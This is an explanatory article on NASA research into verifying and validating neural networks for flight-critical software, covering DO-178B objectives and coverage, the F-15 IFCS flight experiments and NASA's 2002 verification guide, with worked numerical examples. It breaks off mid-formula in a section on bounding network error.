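# NASA Studies on Verifying and Validating Neural Networks in Flight-Critical Software

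## How airborne software is approved, and what a neural network changes

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a training procedure fits to data. From the late 1990s, NASA flew neural networks in the flight control system of a modified F-15 fighter. Over the next two decades, its engineers worked with contractors and regulators to study what evidence would justify trusting a network with an aircraft. This work is part of verification and validation (V&V). Verification checks that software meets its specification, and validation checks that software built to that specification does what is needed. The software studied is flight-critical, meaning that its failure can cause loss of the aircraft.

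Aviation already had a way of approving flight-critical software when the F-15 networks arrived, and most of the NASA studies start from it.

### DO-178B and its levels

RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations, published DO-178B in 1992 as guidance for developers of airborne software. Its successor, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes DO-178C as an update rather than a rewrite, so most findings about one edition also apply to the other.

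The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies complete aircraft and engines, and considers software only as part of them (Rushby 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). The FAA accepts DO-178B as one means of compliance, but nobody has defined the others, so developers tend to treat its guidance as a list of requirements (Jacklin 2008, *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*).

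The manufacturer first works out what would happen if each function on the aircraft failed, either by doing nothing or by doing the wrong thing. The worst outcome determines the software level, which determines how many objectives the applicant must meet. An objective is one numbered item in the DO-178 tables, such as "source code complies with low-level requirements". The failure rates and DO-178B objective counts in the table below come from Rushby, and the coverage measures come from *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001).

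| Level | Worst effect of failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: no continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | Statement, decision, MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | Statement, decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | Statement |
| D | Minor | – | 28 | None |
| E | No effect | – | 0 | None |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation. Suppose a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type flies 3,000 hours per aircraft each year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. Suppose also that each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. For none of these hundred conditions to occur during the fleet's life, each can have a rate of about one in a billion hours.

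A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying, so nobody can establish such a rate by testing. At every level, DO-178B's objectives concern the software's correctness rather than its failure rate, and higher levels have more objectives. Rushby calls this a conundrum because the document doesn't explain why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. He still thinks the approach works, and partly credits the industry's caution and its habit of investigating every accident. When he wrote in 2011, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight control software pushed the nose down because of readings from a faulty sensor, came in 2018 and 2019. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway are more guarded. They accept that the record is good but think little is known about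 whether such standards work, or even what "work" would mean.

### From requirement to tested code

Under DO-178B, engineers turn the system requirements assigned to software into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They then refine these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into source code. For example, the tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues includes a low-level requirement to set x to twice the value of y. A programmer could write 2 × y, y + y or y / 0.5, and a reviewer can easily see that each is right.

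Traceability is the record of links between these steps. A reviewer should be able to follow the links from every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, and from every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement may do something nobody intended, which on an aircraft is often more serious than doing nothing.

Testers write their tests from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs. Once every requirement has its tests, they measure how much of the code those tests ran, which is called structural coverage. The weakest form, statement coverage, measures only whether each statement ran at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues show that a test can run every statement and still miss an error. In their two-line program, the first line divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y equals 0. The second adds 1 to z if z equals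 2 or y is greater than 1. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs every statement, but it would still pass if the programmer had mistakenly typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line.

Decision coverage requires tests to make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the outcome. For the decision "A or B", that takes three tests: only A true, only B true, and neither true. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Rushby points out that MC/DC also forces the requirements to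 be about as detailed as the code, because tests written from them could not otherwise reach every branch, and that it reveals any code those tests cannot reach.

The applicant writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification that explains how it will meet all these objectives, and the FAA must agree to the plan. Designated engineering representatives, whom the FAA approves but the companies employ, do much of the oversight. Jacklin notes that DO-178B has no metric for whether a plan is good enough, so the representative and the FAA have to judge. This was hard to do for learning flight controllers because there were no precedents.

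### The reasoning behind the rules

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by NASA and Honeywell for the FAA, describes the general concept that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it goes into operation. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway finds that DO-178C also assumes, without stating it, that a separate safety process gets the requirements right. DO-178C can treat correctness as enough for safety only because of this process, since correct software can still be dangerous if its requirements are wrong.

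Approval therefore depends on someone being able to write down what the software should do. Engineers often use neural networks because they cannot specify the behaviour, or because the equations would be too hard to derive, so they supply examples instead. In *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) concluded that networks do not fit the existing pattern of software development and certification, because they are trained on data by a learning algorithm instead of being programmed in the usual sense.

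### One neuron, one test

A network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a curve. NASA's first guide to the subject, Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1. With two inputs the whole calculation is

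y = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

A neuron with weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and inputs of 1.0 and 0.6 has a weighted sum of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and its output is tanh(0.5), about 0.462. Larger networks arrange many such neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. To train a network, engineers supply inputs paired with desired outputs, and a program repeatedly shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

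If this neuron is tested like any other airborne code, one test with the inputs above is enough to cover its source, leaving aside the library routine for tanh. The source is a line of arithmetic, which the test runs. The line contains no decisions, so decision coverage and MC/DC require no further tests, although developers usually find MC/DC expensive.

If training had gone wrong and produced weights of 0.2 and +0.5, the sum would be 0.2 + 0.3, which is still 0.5, and the output would still be 0.462. The test would pass with full coverage. But if the second input were −0.6, the good weights would give tanh(1.1), about 0.800, and the bad ones tanh(−0.1), about −0.100. If the output were a rudder command, the two versions would move the rudder in opposite directions.

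Much of the behaviour of ordinary software depends on its branches, so branch coverage partly indicates how thorough the tests were. A neural network's behaviour depends largely on its weights, which coverage tools treat as data. Mackall and colleagues therefore apply code verification to the software that runs the network and treat training separately. Weights also make it harder to trace the software to its requirements. A reviewer can match "y + y" to a requirement to double y, but no requirement corresponds to the number −0.5. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that linking a network to its requirements often depends on demonstrating its behaviour rather than on inspection.

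### Networks that stop learning and networks that do not

A pretrained network (PTNN in NASA's abbreviation) keeps the weights it had when training ended. Wilkinson and colleagues describe one that Goodrich and Barron Associates developed for measuring fuel in flight. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and the sensors are nonlinear, so the conventional method is to look up the fuel level in a very large table. The developers trained a network on data from the same detailed model that would have filled the table, checked it against separate data, and showed mathematically that its output could not go badly wrong between the test points. They then fixed the weights, so the same sensor readings always give the same fuel level. The remaining concerns are much the same as for a conventional design, provided somebody has examined the nonlinearities thoroughly.

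An online-learning network (OLNN) keeps changing in flight. For example, the small neuron could learn by adding to each weight, after each calculation, half the product of the error, the slope of the tanh curve at that point and that weight's input. With weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and inputs of 1.0 and 0.6, the neuron produces 0.462. If the desired output is 0.6, the error is 0.138. The slope is 0.786, so the weights change to 0.854 and −0.467, and the same inputs now produce 0.518.

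To write down the expected result, a tester must therefore know the aircraft's history. If two aircraft have identical software, but one is new and the other has completed a single learning step, they produce different outputs from identical inputs, and both are working as designed. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that the adapted parameters are real numbers, with infinitely many possible values even inside a narrow permitted range, so reviews and tests cannot show that the requirements hold for all of them.

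In NASA's flight control work, "online" means learning in flight. Mackall and colleagues define online-learning networks as learning without a teacher, but a network can also learn in flight towards a desired response that a model supplies. More recently, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) uses "online" to mean that training examples arrive one after another, and engineers may still freeze the result before flight.

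### Feedback, gain scheduling and adaptive control

Flight controllers work by feedback. When the pilot commands a roll rate, for example, sensors measure the actual rate, the controller computes a correction from the difference and moves the control surfaces, and the cycle repeats. The controller's gain is the factor by which it multiplies the difference. Too little gain makes the aircraft respond sluggishly, while too much gain, or too long a delay in the loop, makes the corrections overshoot and can build into a growing oscillation. For a controller with constant gains, engineers have well-proven ways to calculate the stability margin, which is how much extra gain, phase lag or time delay the loop tolerates before it becomes unstable.

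One set of controller gains seldom suits an aircraft at every speed and altitude, so engineers usually use gain scheduling. They work out a set of gains for each of many flight conditions and store the sets in a table, and the flight computer selects one based on airspeed, altitude and aircraft configuration. The controller is fixed at each condition, so engineers can check each set by simulation and flight test where it applies. Wilkinson and colleagues left gain scheduling out of their certification analysis because the standard methods of DO-178B already cover it. Gain scheduling does not work when engineers cannot list the conditions beforehand. Jacklin's examples are structural damage and failed control surfaces, which would need an infinite table.

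Adaptive control adds a second feedback loop around the first. In a common arrangement, software compares the aircraft's measured response with that of a reference model and adjusts the controller until the two agree. It may change the controller's gains directly, or it may estimate properties of the aircraft, such as its aerodynamic coefficients, and use them to calculate the gains separately. A neural network can do the learning in either case, but many adaptive controllers do not use one. An aircraft that has just lost part of a wing needs new gains quickly, but Jacklin reports that fast adaptation often causes high-frequency oscillation, especially when the sensor signals are noisy. He also warns that a controller with enough freedom to save a damaged aircraft could make an undamaged one unflyable if its software malfunctioned.

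### Research flight and civil certification

The F-15 networks flew as NASA research, without civil certification. For a research flight, NASA has to decide whether one particular aircraft, with test pilots aboard, may fly a planned set of manoeuvres. A civil certificate covers every aircraft of a type, carrying passengers, for as long as the type stays in service, which is why the limit is one failure in a billion hours. Jacklin similarly writes that people may tolerate some failures of an adaptive controller in military flights over restricted airspace, but that the same failures are unacceptable in commercial service over civilian airspace.

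The first NASA guide reflects the difference. Mackall and colleagues took their verification steps from a general IEEE standard on software life cycles and checked stability margins against military specifications. Requirements for research code can still be strict, and NASA's current software handbook calls for 100% MC/DC coverage of the agency's own safety-critical code. But a successful research flight is evidence only about one aircraft in the conditions it flew, and the DO-178B objectives still apply. In 2008 Jacklin reported that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in the national airspace, and in 2016 Wilkinson and colleagues knew of none in any commercial aircraft.

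## The networks NASA put on the F-15, 1997 to 2006

The research aircraft was a preproduction F-15B with the tail number NASA 837. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) describes how it differed from a standard fighter. The aircraft had canards, small control surfaces ahead of the wing, made from the horizontal tails of an F-18. Its engine nozzles could swivel to direct the thrust but stayed straight during the network flights. No mechanical linkage connected the cockpit controls to the control surfaces, so the pilot always flew through a digital system with four redundant channels.

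The network flights were part of the Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) project. Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, lists each organization's role in the slides *F-15 IFCS*. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California ran the flights and was responsible for their safety, and its Ames Research Center developed the concepts. Boeing's Phantom Works wrote the conventional and experimental flight control software, and the Institute for Scientific Research wrote the adaptive network software. West Virginia University, Georgia Tech and Texas A&M also took part.

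The partners wanted a controller that could learn how a damaged aircraft flies and help its pilot land it. Mackall and colleagues count at least ten aircraft that had major flight control failures in the preceding thirty years, killing more than 1,100 people. NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) also lists developing V&V procedures among the project's three objectives.

### A verification plan before the first flight

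Dryden needed a way to evaluate the network before flying it, so it supported a graduate student at Loyola Marymount University to propose one. In *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, Broderick (1997) went through NASA's software assurance standard phase by phase and considered which activities still made sense for a network.

Black-box testing, in which testers supply inputs and check outputs without looking inside, needed almost no change. Broderick judged white-box testing, which exercises the internal logic of the code, inapplicable because the code contains only the network's structure and threshold functions, and nobody can test the system until it is trained. Broderick replaced code inspection and unit testing with an evaluation of the training. Developers would first look for outliers and for small groups of points with too much influence on the result, then train on 80% of the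 data and test on the other 20%.

The requirements also had to change. Broderick called the network partly non-deterministic, because nobody could say beforehand exactly what it would output for a given input. (For a pretrained network, this uncertainty is really about the specification.) The basis for evaluation would therefore be a set of requirements together with constraints and goals for the expected behaviour. Testers would run identical cases on a simulated F-15 and then on the real one, and check six characteristics:

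- no circumstance in which the output could harm the pilot or aircraft
- an acceptable error, estimated statistically
- proper sensitivity to the inputs
- a well-understood boundary of acceptable inputs, with the inputs kept inside it
- gradual loss of performance near that boundary
- useful results when some inputs are missing or estimated.

Broderick set no numerical limits for any of these and left the acceptance test plan for others to write. Testing also cannot establish the first item, because it covers every circumstance. Broderick warned that networks that keep training in service could become overtrained and brittle, and recommended maintaining them through a continuing engineering programme, as operators do for hardware.

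### 1999: a pretrained network supplies the aerodynamics

The first network to fly estimated stability and control derivatives but did not command any control surface. These derivatives measure how strongly a force or turning moment on the aircraft responds to an angle, a rotation rate or a surface deflection. An important one is the change in pitching moment with angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If a rise in this angle creates a moment that pushes the nose back down, the aircraft tends to be stable in pitch.

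Simulators usually keep such values in large tables. A network needed much less memory, and the requirements reproduced by Mackall and colleagues allowed it 512 KB of permanent storage. The network's eight inputs were Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip angle, and the positions of the stabilators (the all-moving horizontal tails), canards, rudders and ailerons. It was a collection of small networks, each using three to five of these inputs, with 44 outputs in total. The controller used 26 derivatives. All training took place on the ground, using wind-tunnel data. The software clipped any input outside the trained range, so at 3,000 feet, for example, the network would receive an altitude of 5,000 feet and return the derivatives for that height.

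The derivatives went to a control law called SOFFT, for stochastic optimal feedforward and feedback technique. One part computed how an ideal aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick movements. The other solved a matrix equation, the Riccati equation, ten times a second to find the feedback gains that minimised a weighted sum of deviations and control effort.

A version with one variable shows how this works. Suppose that a deviation x changes at the rate ax + u, where u is the control command, and that the controller sets u = −kx. If deviations and control effort count equally, the Riccati equation gives the gain

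k = a + √(a² + 1).

With a = 1, the deviation would grow without control. The equation gives a gain of 2.414, so the deviation changes at a rate of 1 − 2.414 = −1.414 times its size and decays. If the network wrongly outputs a = −1, the gain is only 0.414. The deviation on the real aircraft then grows at a rate of 0.586 times its size, even though the software has solved the equation correctly. An error in the derivatives therefore affects the control surfaces through the gains.

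NASA introduced the network in stages. According to NASA Tech Briefs, it first ran passively, receiving flight data while its outputs went only to the recording instruments. Engineers then connected it to the controller, and the pilot could switch quickly back to the conventional mode. NASA's fact sheet lists 15 flights in a small part of the aircraft's range of speeds and altitudes, from about Mach 0.6 to 0.9 at 15,000 feet and Mach 0.85 to 1.4 at 35,000 feet. The 1999 system did not learn in flight, although Flight International reported at the time that the software could "relearn" to fly the aircraft six times a second.

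*Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control* (Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak, 2003) reports that the actual roll rate matched the commanded rate very closely, but that pilots noticed degraded handling in pitch. NASA told Flight International that the aircraft overshot slightly in pitch and that some pilots found it "a bit sloppy".

The explanation was a mistake in the training data. The wind-tunnel data described an earlier version of the aircraft with rectangular engine nozzles, whereas NASA 837 had round ones. Williams-Hayes writes that nobody realised this until the 1999 flights were over. Broderick had insisted that the training data represent what the network would encounter in flight, but testing with the 80/20 split could not reveal the mistake, because the test data would have described the same wrong nozzles. The project also required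 a maximum error of 15% and an average below 5%, but if the test data came from the same database, a network could meet that requirement while modelling the wrong aircraft.

### 2003: identifying the aircraft in flight

When the project resumed in 2001, the team left the network unchanged so that they could use the nozzle error to test whether a learning system could find and correct a real mistake.

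The second design, known as Generation 1, kept the pretrained network and SOFFT and added two components. The first was parameter identification, an algorithm that estimated derivatives by comparing control surface movements with the aircraft's response over the last ten seconds. Hageman and colleagues had to reduce its output from 26 derivatives to 13, because in normal flying several surfaces move together and the algorithm cannot separate their effects. The other 13 came from the pretrained network. Each estimate also had to pass tests checking that its statistical error was low, that the error stayed low for long enough, and that the aircraft had moved enough to provide information.

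These estimates were lost as the ten-second window moved on, and the algorithm produced no valid ones in steady flight. The second component, the Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS) network, therefore stored corrections to the pretrained values. Jorgensen had developed the network at Ames and tested it in simulation, as described in *Direct Adaptive Aircraft Control Using Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (1997). For the flights, it learned the difference between the identified and pretrained derivatives. If the pretrained value was −0.010 and the identified value −0.008, for example, it would store a correction of +0.002 for that flight condition. Its inputs were Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip and surface positions. The software added the network's output to the current pretrained value and passed the sum to SOFFT.

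### How the DCS network learns

A DCS network is a set of cells, each with a position in the space of flight conditions and a stored correction. Links join cells that represent neighbouring conditions. NASA Tech Briefs (2006) describes a program that begins with two cells and grows. When a valid correction arrives, learning proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The program measures the distance from the current flight condition to every cell and picks the nearest. Engineers first scale the inputs, which determines what counts as near. On the F-15 they usually made Mach number matter most and angle of attack second.
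2. It strengthens the link between the nearest cell and the second nearest, and lets the nearest cell's other links decay.
3. It prunes any link that has become too weak, so cells that no longer respond to similar conditions stop being neighbours.
4. It moves the nearest cell part of the way towards the new data and its linked neighbours a smaller part, and adjusts their stored corrections. With a learning rate of 0.1, a cell at Mach 0.80 that receives data from Mach 0.90 moves to 0.81.
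5. If the error remains too large, it adds a cell where the most error has built up.

To recall a correction, the program again finds the nearest cell, and the links determine which neighbours contribute. The output can therefore change abruptly when a small change in flight condition selects a different cell or when a link is lost. For this reason, Mackall and colleagues want testers to examine the entire boundary between regions, not just its corners and midpoints.

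Hageman and colleagues ran into a related problem in which recall sometimes jumped to cells that had received almost no training and still held values near zero. They solved it by copying the first valid correction into every cell. This smoothed the early output, but it also applied one estimate from one flight condition everywhere until other data replaced it. They also split the original network into five, one for each force or moment, because it trained slowly and let the axes interfere with each other.

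If one of the 13 fixed derivatives was wrong, the identification algorithm compensated by distorting the 13 it estimated. DCS could then learn a distorted value and return it to the controller much later, when the aircraft came back to that flight condition. A safety monitor compared the derivatives with known limits and switched the experimental system off if they went too far outside those limits or stayed outside them too long.

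### What the early DCS flights tested

Flights in early 2003 collected data for analysis on the ground. During a rapid acceleration, the identification algorithm used a ten-second window, and the flight condition changed too much within it to produce valid estimates, so DCS learned nothing from that part of the flight. It learned during later, steadier parts and ended with 22 cells and 70 links.

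In piloted simulations of the complete loop, Hageman and colleagues changed the aircraft's pitching derivative. With learning off, the system no longer followed the pilot's commands well. After they turned learning on and the pilot made one set of sharp pitch, roll and yaw inputs, the aircraft followed commands closely again.

In summer 2003 both algorithms ran aboard the aircraft, but their corrections went to recorders and the control room and never reached SOFFT. The most informative test was an automated 15-second manoeuvre at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet that moved each type of surface at its own frequency, so that the algorithm could separate their effects. Williams-Hayes compares two runs:

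| Derivative | Correction, first run | Correction, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Pitching moment from angle of attack | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Pitching moment from stabilator | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Vertical force from angle of attack | 0.0017 | 0.0030 |
| Vertical force from stabilator | −0.0012 | −0.0006 |

The pitching corrections were consistent, but the force corrections differed by a factor of nearly two. The first pitching correction changed the pretrained value by more than half. When Williams-Hayes put the corrections from the first run into a simulation, it responded more like the real aircraft, and one standard measure of predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 (adequate, but with more work for the pilot) to Level 1 (satisfactory).

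This is fairly good evidence that the system found the nozzle error, but much weaker evidence that the learning was safe to use, because the corrections could not affect the aircraft's motion. When they can, each correction changes the gains, which change how the aircraft moves, and that movement becomes the data for the next correction.

### The third design: correcting the tracking error directly

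The Generation 2 design left out parameter identification. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft*, call it direct adaptive control, because the network adds its output straight to the controller's command. Generation 1 was indirect, since it changed a model from which the controller then calculated its gains. (NASA's 2002 fact sheet partly reverses these labels.)

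Generation 2 used dynamic inversion. A reference model turned the pilot's inputs into desired pitch and roll rates. The controller calculated the angular acceleration needed to achieve them, then inverted a model of the aircraft to find the control surface positions that should produce it. The aircraft model initially used constant derivatives for one flight condition, so the network had to correct the model's errors at other conditions and after damage.

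West Virginia University and Dryden compared three candidate networks for this job (Perhinschi, Burken and colleagues, *Performance Comparison of Different Neural Augmentation for the NASA Gen_2 IFCS F-15*). The aircraft flew with sigma-pi networks, which multiply inputs together (pi), weight the products and add them up (sigma). Each axis had its own network, with six inputs for roll, seven for pitch and ten for yaw. In Bosworth's slides, the pitch inputs are the pitch, roll and yaw commands, the present and accumulated pitch errors, angle of attack and a constant. Each network's output is an angular acceleration, which the controller subtracts from its own command.

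The weights change 80 times a second by

ΔW = −G (E·B + L·|E|·W) Δt,

where E combines the present and accumulated tracking error, B is the product of inputs that belongs to the weight W, G sets the learning speed and L provides damping. Suppose that B = 1, G = 0.5 and E stays at 2 because the aircraft is responding too slowly. Without damping, each step of 0.0125 seconds lowers the weight by 0.0125. After one second the weight has fallen from 0 to −1, which adds 1 to the acceleration command. If the error never went away, the weight would keep falling indefinitely. With L = 0.5 it would settle at −2.

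Burken and colleagues found that a large G makes the network learn faster but can cause sudden jumps in its output, as weights overshoot and sometimes change sign before they settle. Adding inputs lets the network recognise more kinds of error but slows its adaptation.

This design was harder to verify than Generation 1. An engineer could compare a DCS correction with wind-tunnel data and reject it as physically implausible, but no wind-tunnel value corresponds to a sigma-pi weight. An error in the network also enters the acceleration command directly, without first passing through an aircraft model. In a 2002 fact sheet, NASA had anticipated that the closer integration would require advances in how engineers qualify learning systems for flight. The network ran as lower-class software on a single-channel computer, and a limiter in the main flight control system restricted the network's commands.

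Before the flights, Burken and colleagues simulated two failures at Mach 0.7. In one, they reversed and halved the canard movement, which made the aircraft less stable. It overshot two or three times after each pitch command without the network, but followed the third command closely with it. In the other, they locked the right stabilator four degrees from its normal position, and the network reduced the unwanted vertical acceleration during rolls by about 40%. Both simulations used prerecorded stick movements, so no pilot was reacting to the aircraft while the network adapted. After flights began in early 2006, Bosworth reported that adaptation to a frozen stabilator made the aircraft prone to oscillations between the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response.

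## NASA's first process guide, 2002: checking a pretrained network

Dryden and Ames completed the guide by Mackall and colleagues in June 2002, after the 1999 network had flown and while the F-15 team was preparing to fly its first learning network. The guide mainly covers how engineers should check pretrained networks like the 1999 one. It includes what NASA then knew about the DCS design, but explicitly leaves the verification of networks that learn in flight to research still under way.

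The guide takes its framework from the life-cycle standard IEEE/EIA 12207 and adds checks for networks at each stage. It lists DO-178B only as further guidance and does not go through that document's objectives, so a manufacturer could not use the guide to work out which ones a network would fail.

Mackall and colleagues consider a network with fixed weights easier to verify because testers can calculate its expected output beforehand, within an acceptable error. Testers can therefore still use ordinary test cases.

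### What the guide adds at each stage

| Stage | Addition for a network |
|---|---|
| Contract and planning | Neural network specialists on the team, and test engineers with experience of safety-critical systems |
| Requirements | Type of network, learning algorithm, input and output ranges, permitted errors, training data, rule for stopping the training |
| Design | Independent test data, and numerical checks on ranges, scaling, sensitivity and training |
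| Code | Ordinary white-box tests of the program that runs the network |
| Integration | Matching scales and data formats between the network and the rest of the flight control system |
| Validation | Stability margins, failed inputs, timing and assessment by pilots |

Most of the new work is in the requirements and design. The training data must include everything that affects the aircraft's behaviour. For a landing, that means the flap setting and landing gear position as well as Mach number, altitude and angle of attack. As a rule of thumb, the number of training examples should be the number of weights divided by the permitted error, so a network with 50 weights and a permitted error of 1% needs about 5,000 examples. Adding weights to reduce the error is risky, because a network with too many may fit its training data closely and do badly on anything else.

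Engineers then test the network on data it has not seen and record the largest, average and smallest errors. The guide warns that a low average error does not mean the network has learned the whole flight envelope. If a project reuses an old network on a new system, as the F-15 team did with the 1999 network, engineers must also check that the weights have not changed in the transfer. For networks that keep learning, the guide adds a check on any mathematical proof of stability.

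Reviewers often judge a network by graphs of its output, but typical tools for tracking requirements had nowhere to store graphs as evidence. The guide suggests that a project may need to archive the graphics viewer along with the graphs, so that someone can still open the files years later.

### The specification that flew

An appendix reproduces sample requirements for the 1999 network, which flew as Class B software, the guide's category for experimental vehicles. According to the guide, this specification contains only some of what Class A software, the category for manned flight, would need.

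The network had to run about 40 times a second. Its developers prepared 34 training sets, each with roughly 500 to 100,000 records, for altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to 1.6. They left out the landing configuration and swivelled nozzles. They also limited upward canard deflections in the training data to 5 degrees, although the canards could move 15, because the aircraft's control schedule never went beyond 5.

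The specification has at least one serious gap. Some of the small networks had large errors or grew too big at certain flight conditions, so the developers reduced the range of conditions those networks covered. According to the document, no data exist on which networks have the reduced range. Testers need this information because a network's output may be badly wrong outside its training range.

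The requirements also covered the complete control system. Engineers had to shift each of the eight inputs at two flight conditions, Mach 0.64 at 16,000 feet and Mach 1.35 at 34,000 feet. For example, they moved the angle of attack by up to 2 degrees either way in quarter-degree steps, and the Mach number by up to 0.04 in steps of 0.005. They also had to double and halve three important derivatives. In every case the flying qualities had to stay acceptable and the stability margins within limits. These tests are useful because they measure how an error affects the aircraft, but two flight conditions are a small sample of the flight envelope.

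### Ranges, round-off and scaling

The guide's most technical appendix treats the network as numerical code and looks for places where arithmetic could go wrong, including some simple ones. A lower limit of zero on altitude would be wrong in parts of Death Valley, which are below sea level. A formula that divides by the cosine of an angle fails at 90 degrees. Units must match throughout the system, and the appendix cites the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because of a unit mismatch.

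Round-off occurs because computers store a limited number of digits. In single precision, 100,000,001 and 100,000,000 become the same number. Training works from the difference between the desired and actual output, so if round-off turns a small difference into zero, training stops as though the network were perfect. Library functions such as the exponential also need checking over their whole range. The appendix describes a recent encounter with an inaccurate one on a Lego robot controller.

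Scaling matters when quantities differ greatly in size. Altitude runs to tens of thousands of feet, while an angle in radians is usually below one, so training may give the angle too little weight even where it matters more. The default error limit can also be too loose for small outputs. In one trial on F-15 derivatives with default settings, the training software reported success after only 100 iterations because the total squared error was below the limit of 0.001, which meant very little for derivatives that small. The guide's sample of training data has 15 rows, with values between about −0.007 and 0.007. A network that output zero for every row would have a total squared error of about 0.0002 and would meet the limit.

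Bad scaling can make even a trivial task hard. In another example, a network with one tanh neuron has to reproduce its own input, so that

v · tanh(wx) ≈ x.

The neuron's weighted input must stay near zero, where tanh is almost a straight line. This requires a small w, and v must be about 1/w to compensate. For an error of at most 1% on inputs up to 1, w can be about 0.17 and v about 5.8. For inputs up to 1,000, w and v must be about 0.00017 and 5,800, and training becomes extremely slow and may never finish. The usual remedy is to rescale every input to a common range, such as 0 to 1.

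### Conditioning and when to stop

Training searches for the weights with the smallest error. The search is difficult if, near the best weights, the error rises steeply in one direction and barely changes in another. The condition number measures this difference as the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least (formally, of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the error's matrix of second derivatives).

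Suppose two weights are at distances a and b from their best values, and the error is ½(100a² + b²). The condition number is 100. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 reduces a to zero in one step but shrinks b by 1% per step, so it takes about 460 steps to reduce b to a hundredth of its starting value. With a step size above 0.02, a would grow instead. If the condition number were 1, a single step could reduce both distances to zero.

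Training may stop when the error reaches a target, after a fixed number of steps, or when progress stalls. Stopping at a step limit or in a stall does not show that the network has learned its task, so engineers must check afterwards whether training reached a minimum of the error. Even then, it may be a local minimum, with much better weights elsewhere. The appendix shows three search methods on a standard test function with a curved valley. One reached the bottom, one stalled far away, and one took large steps in the wrong direction.

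### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is the amount by which the output changes when an input changes slightly. For a single neuron y = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), the sensitivity to input i is

wᵢ(1 − y²).

The good neuron has weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and the badly trained one has weights of 0.2 and 0.5. With inputs of 1.0 and 0.6, both output 0.462. The good neuron's sensitivities to the two inputs are 0.63 and −0.39, while the bad one's are 0.16 and 0.39. A small increase in the second input therefore lowers the good neuron's output and raises the bad one's. An engineer who knows which way the output should move can use sensitivity analysis to find an error that the ordinary test missed at the same inputs.

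The output's sensitivity to a weight is xᵢ(1 − y²), which is 0.79 for the first weight here. An error of 0.01 in storing that weight would change the output by about 0.008.

For a larger example, the guide uses a surface with two smooth areas and a sharp step between them, like one that might occur as an aircraft passes the speed of sound. A network with eight hidden neurons learned the surface from 656 evenly spaced points. The network's sensitivity was low in the smooth areas and high at the step, where the guide advises closer analysis. Testers can space their points more widely elsewhere. The guide also says that one correct output guarantees correct behaviour in the area around it, but this holds only if the network has no abrupt changes between test points, which the guide assumes.

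### Bounding the error between test points

Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who worked for the aerospace supplier Goodrich, replaced this assumption with a calculation. *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) covers a network trained to replace a large look-up table. The method measures the network's error on a uniform grid of test points, then bounds the error everywhere else using the fastest rates at which the outputs of the network and the table can change.

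Suppose the network has one input, the test points are 0.1 apart, and the error at each is at most 0.02. Suppose also that the network's output can change by at most 0.3 per unit of input and the table's by at most 0.2. The error is the difference between them, so it can change by at most 0.5 per unit. No input is more than 0.05 from a test point, so the error anywhere is at most

0.02 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.045.

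If the requirement allows an error of 0.05, the network meets it for every input in the range. If it allows only 0.03, the result is inconclusive, because the true error may be well below the bound. The engineer can then use a finer grid. If the points are 0.025 apart and the error at each is still no more than 0.02, the bound falls to about 0.026.

The fastest possible rate of change, known as a Lipschitz constant, comes directly from the weights. Zakrzewski, in the patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, gives several formulas. For a tanh network with one hidden layer, one of them is

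K = Σₖ |vₖ| √(Σᵢ wₖᵢ²),

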